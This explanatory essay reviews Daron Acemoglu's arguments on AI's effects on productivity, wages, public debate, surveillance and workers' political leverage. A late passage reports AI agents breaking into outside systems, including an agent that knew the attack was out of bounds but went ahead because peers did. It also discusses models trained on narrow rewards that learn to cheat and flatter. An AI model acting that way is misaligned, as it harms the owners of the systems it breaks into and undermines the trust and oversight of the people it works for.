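- Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of costs in those tasks.

Acemoglu then cut the estimate to under 0.53 percent, because the early experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, such as treating a patient with several illnesses, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no clear measure of success for AI to learn from.

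Economists can disagree widely about what numbers to put into the formula. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compares his inputs with those of other economists. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the first three inputs at 60, 50 and 40 percent and labor's share at 57 percent, and got a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. Korinek and four co-authors, in a 2026 paper hosted by the AI company Anthropic, give scenarios of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent over six years. Even their lowest scenario passes Acemoglu's ten-year ceiling by 2030.

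Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision and the 27 percent from experiments with early chat assistants. Replacing the 23 percent with 100 percent would raise his total to only 2.9 percent, so a large gain would require AI to do more kinds of work or do it far more cheaply. Critics add that his calculation largely leaves out AI's effect on research, where faster discovery could raise growth in every industry.

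*The Economist* discussed the estimate on August 17, 2026, in an article whose headline called Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing", as Mindel (2026) recounts in *Extraordinary Machine*. Much of the article concerned his work on colonial institutions, which has no bearing on AI. Former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers had also criticized the productivity analysis, and Acemoglu conceded that he had missed "agentic AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'* (2026). Acemoglu replied on X that the article "feels like a hit piece" and that he had asked the magazine for space to respond, but he did not defend the estimate there.

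His defense is clearer in his interviews. In June he said that huge productivity gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, machines that match people at nearly all mental work (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). In August he saw little wide adoption beyond coding (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). In *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), his slides for a World Bank talk, he listed large gains on single tasks, including programmers who worked 56 percent faster, but called the overall results mixed.

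In coding, savings now far exceed 27 percent. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work and an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The same month, the evaluator METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

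Software is a small part of the economy, and a system that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check it, so these results don't establish the 13.4 percent scenario. But 0.66 percent is no longer a believable ceiling, because two of its inputs are based on tools much weaker than those firms can now buy.

Larger gains weaken Acemoglu's claims that AI fails to raise productivity and pushes down average wages. In the table above, wages rise when output grows by 15 percent. But larger gains don't remove the conflict over who benefits. If the machine in the earlier example cost 1 instead of 19, society would lose only 1, but the worker, who costs 20 and has no other use for her time, would still lose 20 while the firm gained 19. Cheaper AI turns most of the waste into a transfer from workers to owners. This fits the 2024 paper's prediction that AI will widen the gap between income from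 capital and income from labor, but raise inequality among workers less than earlier automation did. A government could make up nearly all of the worker's loss by taxing the firm's gain of 19, but almost none of it if the firm gained only 1.

### Steering AI toward new tasks

Acemoglu would still rather change what developers build than compensate people afterward. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in remarks that the MIT Stone Center reposted, that marketing AI agents as replacements for humans is "a losing proposition". He, Autor and Johnson proposed a "pro-worker AI" program in 2023 and a longer one in 2026. Its measures include equal taxes on labor and machines, public money for tools that complement people, AI experts in government, more say for workers, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

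Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They give the example of three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first lets untrained people do the work by following instructions, which makes trained mechanics' skills less valuable. The second helps mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also lets juniors compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, where there are almost no existing workers to undercut. Only the third is clearly pro-worker by their definition.

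The effects of real technologies are rarely so clear. Ride-hailing apps made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets almost worthless. Between 2000 and 2018, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average, while their number rose by about 170 percent. The apps hurt the drivers already in the trade and gave many other people work they preferred to their alternatives.

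Gans thinks this ambiguity ruins the proposal. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill to more people tends to lower the skill's price. He points out that schools do the same thing, and nobody calls universal literacy anti-worker for ending the advantage of the few who could already read. He also doubts that anyone can predict what a technology will do to workers, and he wants economists to start by identifying what the market fails to price. Even Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), which sided with Acemoglu against *The Economist*, called his proposals "all too vague".

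Acemoglu treats this as a problem of measurement. Economists can track how the labor share changes when an industry adopts a technology, and they can count new kinds of work, as Autor and others have done for the United States back to 1940. But they can measure these effects only after firms have adopted the technology, and they may still disagree about the results. The blogger Noah Smith complains that Acemoglu warns about automation pushing wages down while a 2026 paper of his, on falling birth rates, relies on automation raising them (Smith). The task model allows for both effects, because where young workers are scarce, the people a machine replaces have good alternatives. Still, if whether automation raises or lowers wages depends so much on circumstances, an official choosing between two AI products will often guess wrong.

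Tax reform avoids that guess by removing a known distortion and letting firms work out which machines are still worth buying. It therefore meets Gans's demand to identify something the market misprices. But reform alone would not create new tasks, and a tax set too high would block machines that society should want.

Research support and public purchasing require more judgment, but governments already make such choices. They paid for 43 percent of American health care in 2023 and cover 92 percent of school spending. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records and penalized those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Governments can therefore spread a technology quickly, but they won't necessarily choose a good one. Acemoglu and his co-authors are helping to develop an AI assistant for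 teachers and plan to evaluate it first in a large Indian state. From a trial like that, a government can learn whether pupils learn more and whether schools want more teachers before it buys the tool for everyone. Creating new tasks isn't enough to justify support, since Acemoglu himself counts designing algorithms for online manipulation among the new tasks that may do harm.

Giving workers a say in how a firm uses new tools would bring in people who know which parts of a job need judgment and which are drudgery. But workers also have a reason to protect the jobs they hold, even when a machine would free them for something better. If a union bargains only over pay, it widens the gap between the wage and what the worker's labor would be worth elsewhere, which gives the employer more reason to automate. Bargaining over new tools and how the firm uses them would address excessive automation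 more directly.

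## Does AI weaken public debate and workers' political power?

Better rules for AI depend on people who can argue in public, protest and, if need be, strike. Acemoglu thinks AI may weaken all three, though this is the most speculative part of the essay.

### Why a platform might want an echo chamber

An *echo chamber* is a network in which people mostly receive messages from those who agree with them. In a model Acemoglu developed with Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius, a person decides whether to share an article. She is worse off if others find out it was false. An article that fits her politics seems more likely to be true, so she checks it less. If her followers have the same politics, they are unlikely to challenge it, which makes sharing it even safer.

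The following example uses invented numbers but follows the logic of the model. A platform hosts a left-wing and a right-wing community of 100 people each, and a right-wing article arrives in the right-wing one. If the platform keeps the two apart, 60 people share the article whether or not it is reliable. If it connects them and the article is reliable, 110 people share it, 60 on the right and 50 on the left. If it connects them and the article is unreliable, left-wing readers expose it, right-wing readers become cautious, and only 25 people share it. A platform that wants as much sharing as possible will therefore connect the communities when news is reliable and separate them when it is unreliable, which is when people most need to hear from the other side.

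This can happen only if the platform profits from engagement and knows its users' leanings, and if unreliable stories mostly reach people who already agree with them.

Acemoglu also suspects that online talk favors gossip over politics, because people trust strangers less than friends. Suppose sharing gossip is worth 1 to a woman, while sharing political news is worth 3 times the change in her listener's belief. Her listener is undecided, at 50 percent. If he trusts her fully, her news moves him to 100 percent, which is worth 1.5 to her, so she talks politics. If he sees a 20 percent chance that she is an extremist who would mislead him, he moves only to 83 percent. That is worth 1, the same as gossip, so if he were any more suspicious, she would gossip instead.

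One large experiment counts against this idea. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, paid some of about 35,000 users to leave their accounts for six weeks. People who left Facebook participated less in politics, with most of the drop in online activity. Facebook apparently increased their political activity, although the experiment doesn't show whether the discussions were any good.

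### What happens when researchers change the feed

Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 US election tested echo chambers more directly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, cut the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Their 23,377 participants showed no measurable change in polarization, extremity or belief in false claims. In a study of more than 40,000 people, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The rise in untrustworthy material fits poorly with Acemoglu's model, which would lead us to expect more of it in the engagement-driven feed.

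Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. The experiments also changed a person's feed without changing her friends' feeds. In Acemoglu's model, people share carelessly because of what they expect their whole network to do, and an experiment on scattered individuals can't change those expectations.

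Later studies on X found larger effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, users who saw less hostility felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved users toward conservative positions on some issues, but switching it off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to. This may help explain why the 2020 studies, which took the algorithm away from people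 who already had it, found so little effect. It also gives some support to Acemoglu's fear that the effects will continue after their cause is removed.

The way a platform ranks posts can change political views, but the X experiments tested the effects of hostile posts and of the algorithm as a whole, not the effect of grouping like-minded people. None of these studies tests the model's most distinctive prediction, that platforms separate people more when the news gets less reliable.

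### Persuasion by chatbots

The essay appeared before ChatGPT and doesn't cover the use of chatbots to persuade voters in one-on-one conversations. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

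In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Manipulation of consumers works differently, because a platform gains its advantage from what it knows about the customer.

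These participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to start one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary methods were much easier to scale. A company whose assistant people already use every day would not have to pay for their attention. Such assistants probably pose a greater risk than campaign chatbots, but these trials did not measure it.

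### When governments can identify protesters

Acemoglu and his frequent co-author James Robinson have long argued that elites share power when they fear unrest. The essay's example from a democracy is the American civil rights movement. Reform in the South would probably have come later without the protests, which even federal politicians who opposed segregation disliked at first. Face recognition and software that searches messages for dissent could weaken the pressure that protests put on elites.

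In the essay's model, an elite chooses a policy and citizens decide whether to protest. Citizens want a policy of 0. In this example, the elite wants 1 and has chosen 0.5. Protesting is worth 0.5 to each citizen, but the personal burden of protesting is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. If the police identify a protester, that person also suffers a punishment of 0.4.

| Share of population police can identify | Share who protest | Protester's risk of punishment |
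|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 16% | 10% | 100% |

The sudden drop at the end occurs because protesters protect one another. When some stay home, the risk to the others rises, so more stay home too. A small improvement in surveillance can therefore break up a large protest.

Acemoglu concludes that the elite will then withdraw concessions, but his algebra doesn't establish this. The appendix has a sign error in the formula for how strongly protest responds to policy. With the sign corrected, better surveillance can make protest more sensitive to policy, and the elite may soften its policy slightly to prevent protest. Suppose higher policy numbers favor the elite, and the chance that a protest succeeds equals the share of citizens who join it. If the elite can't identify anyone, it chooses a policy of 0.5, half the citizens protest, and the average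 outcome is 0.25. If it can identify 10 percent of the population, it chooses a policy just under 0.4. This policy is milder, but nobody protests, so the outcome is also just under 0.4, which is worse for citizens than 0.25. Acemoglu is therefore right that surveillance moves outcomes toward the elite, but the policies themselves need not become harsher.

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched government contracts with reports of unrest. Local governments bought more face recognition technology after unrest, and where they had more of it, conditions that usually lead to protests produced fewer of them. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including for commercial customers. This fits Acemoglu's argument that demand for a harmful use attracts further innovation.

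Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, comes closer to testing the effect on concessions. As digital surveillance systems spread across Chinese counties, arrests of activists rose and local governments provided fewer public goods. Together the two studies make surveillance the best supported of the essay's political harms, at least in an authoritarian state. Neither study shows how much the same tools would deter protest in a country with independent courts and a free press.

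### Monitoring at work

Employers also gain from monitoring workers. Suppose a day's effort is as bad for a worker as losing 10 in pay. If she shirks, her employer catches her half the time and pays her nothing. She will work only if the wage is at least 20. At that wage, she gets 10 on average whether she works or shirks, after subtracting the value of her effort. If a monitoring system catches shirkers 80 percent of the time, the employer needs to pay her only 12.5.

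If the extra monitoring costs 5, the firm saves 7.5 in wages and gains 2.5. The worker loses 7.5. She was already working hard, so output doesn't change. The firm and the worker together are therefore 5 worse off.

The example keeps the number of workers fixed. In the full model, lower labor costs can lead a firm to hire more people, and Acemoglu acknowledges that better monitoring may not reduce welfare if employers could previously see very little. For example, *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports an experiment that gave some Kenyan minibus owners data from tracking devices. The owners changed their drivers' contracts, drivers took fewer risks, and profits rose.

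Established workplaces may gain less from electronic monitoring. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, although it slightly increased stress. Acemoglu's argument also requires evidence that monitoring lowers pay, which they didn't examine. Monitoring also matters politically, because software that records whom workers talk to can reveal who is organizing a union.

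### When owners no longer need cooperation

Workers can pressure the powerful without taking to the streets, because factories and offices stop without them. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Acemoglu said that wages rose in the industrial age because firms needed more workers to expand. The essay extends this reasoning to politics, arguing that owners accept redistribution and democracy partly to keep workers cooperating, and that automation reduces what owners lose if cooperation ends.

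Suppose an economy has 2 units of capital and 1 of labor. If machines do a share *I* of the tasks, output is 2 to the power *I*. Workers expect an income of 0.9. If they get less, they stop cooperating and labor becomes half as productive. Owners can either top up wages to 0.9 or refuse and keep capital's share of a smaller output.

| Tasks automated | Owners keep by paying | Owners keep by refusing |
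|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

At 30 percent automation, output is 1.23 and owners keep 0.33 after paying the workers. If the owners refused to pay, output would fall to 0.76 and they would keep 0.23, so they pay. Above about 52 percent automation, they do better by refusing. At 60 percent, refusing gains the owners 0.07, but the workers lose 0.44. The workers lose more than the owners gain because total output falls.

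The 2021 text uses a different formula for owners' income if they refuse. It counts all of the reduced output as their income, although the sentence introducing the formula describes that income as the market return to capital. Under this formula, owners would keep 0.76 by refusing at 30 percent automation and would already prefer to refuse. The chapter published in 2023 contains the same mistake. Both of Acemoglu's main results still hold after the correction. Refusal is more attractive when automation adds little to output, and beyond some level of automation owners prefer to refuse even when productivity gains are large.

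The outcome also depends on how much damage workers can do by withdrawing cooperation. If this cut their productivity to a fifth of its normal level instead of half, owners would still pay at 60 percent automation. A small group that runs a power grid might keep its leverage long after most office workers had lost theirs. The model leaves out protest and revolution, as Acemoglu notes, so owners in the model who refuse to pay risk only lower output.

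Nobody seems to have tested whether automation makes owners less willing to share power. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right, but this is evidence about how workers vote rather than what elites concede. In England, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more rioting in 1830 where farmers had adopted threshing machines, and Aidt and Franck (2015) found that the riots increased support for the reform of Parliament that followed. Automation helped to extend democracy in that case because displaced workers could still frighten the elite. To test Acemoglu's argument, researchers would need to find out whether governments or employers make fewer concessions where machines have reduced the damage a strike can do.

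### Regulating before the damage

Under Acemoglu's precautionary principle, governments would slow uses of AI whose damage would be hard to undo. Political communication is the leading example. The X experiment gives the principle more support than it had in 2021, because turning off the algorithm did not reverse its effect.

Gans fears that such rules stifle experiment, and he is optimistic about dealing with AI's faults afterward because societies have learned to live with faulty people. His objection is strong against broad limits on AI and has some force for social media, because researchers learned what feeds do by varying them. A rule that lets platforms test a new ranking system on a limited group, while outside researchers measure the effects, would preserve much of that learning. A government with advance control over political communication can also use it against its critics.

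European law already contains parts of this approach:

- **Social media.** The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data.
- **Surveillance.** Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned social scoring and most live face recognition by police in public places. It exempts national security.
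- **Work.** The AI Act also bans most systems that infer employees' emotions. A separate directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, stops gig platforms from using personal data to predict whether workers will organize.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The principle offers little protection in authoritarian countries, because the government would have to restrain its own surveillance. Limits on exports of surveillance equipment might do more there.

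### Who controls AI?

The essay has been cited outside economics, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). Two later works make arguments much like its claim about workers' cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI replaces human participation, those institutions may stop serving human interests, even without a sudden takeover by machines. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, April 2025) compares the future to an oil state, whose rulers can live on oil money and have little reason to invest in their citizens.

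Acemoglu's claim is narrower than that of Kulveit and colleagues, who think that even owners could eventually lose control. In his model, human owners stay in charge and choose to stop sharing. The oil comparison offers indirect evidence, but political scientists disagree about it. Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause authoritarian rule.

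Acemoglu wrote in 2021 that fears of machines escaping human control were "somewhat overblown" and often distracted from nearer problems. The blogger Scott Alexander had already attacked a newspaper article in which Acemoglu made a similar argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander argued that the evidence Acemoglu cited for damage to employment did not support his claims.

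Acemoglu's position has since shifted. His September 2026 article *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu 2026), reprinted by Social Europe as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu 2026), calls preventing rogue superintelligence the "more urgent challenge", though it treats this as separate from the question of whose interests AI serves. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One of OpenAI's agents had recognized that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Acemoglu still sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape control.

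Acemoglu blames *distorted intelligence*. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for scoring well on narrow measures, such as completed tasks or user approval, and the model learns to cheat or flatter where that raises its score. He suspects that retraining the whole model for one task after another also damages its general behavior, though he admits nobody can be sure. He proposes using measures that are harder to game and confining models to defined fields, such as legal work.

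In his October 2026 exchange with Acemoglu, Gans replied that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what safety researchers have long feared. This is a good objection, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous when it is more capable. Acemoglu's diagnosis is therefore no reason to worry less about advanced systems.

Gans and Acemoglu agree on more than their dispute over restrictions suggests. Gans accepts that people at AI companies impose their choices on everyone else when they set their models' objectives. Acemoglu argues that if AI will change society as much as its makers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He denies that polarization, the complexity of the subject, competition between laboratories or their leaders' good intentions justify leaving that decision to experts. He says polarization can be overcome and that big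 decisions sometimes bring societies together.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is much bleaker. It argues that expecting today's democratic institutions to restrain AI is "simply delusional", since they have not reversed the inequality that private economic power produces. That goes too far, given the European bans, but the paper does identify a difficulty for Acemoglu, who relies on democracy to fix a technology that he thinks weakens democracy.

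Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, proposes "working-class liberalism". According to MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*, he wants to bring workers back into a broad democratic coalition after deindustrialization left many alienated from democratic institutions. Critics on the left like this aim but doubt his way of pursuing it. Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026) argues that he needs a fuller account of class, war and worker organization. In the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, Wang Yilin (汪, 2026), in *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism"), calls the program a new utopia. Wang argues that workers won their gains through struggle and bargaining power, which public deliberation can't replace when one side is much stronger.

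The criticism also applies to the 2021 model, in which workers withdraw their cooperation together as soon as their income falls below what they expect. Real workers have to organize first, and each may hope someone else will take the risk. Where they cannot organize, owners could stop making concessions well before machines have taken over half the work.
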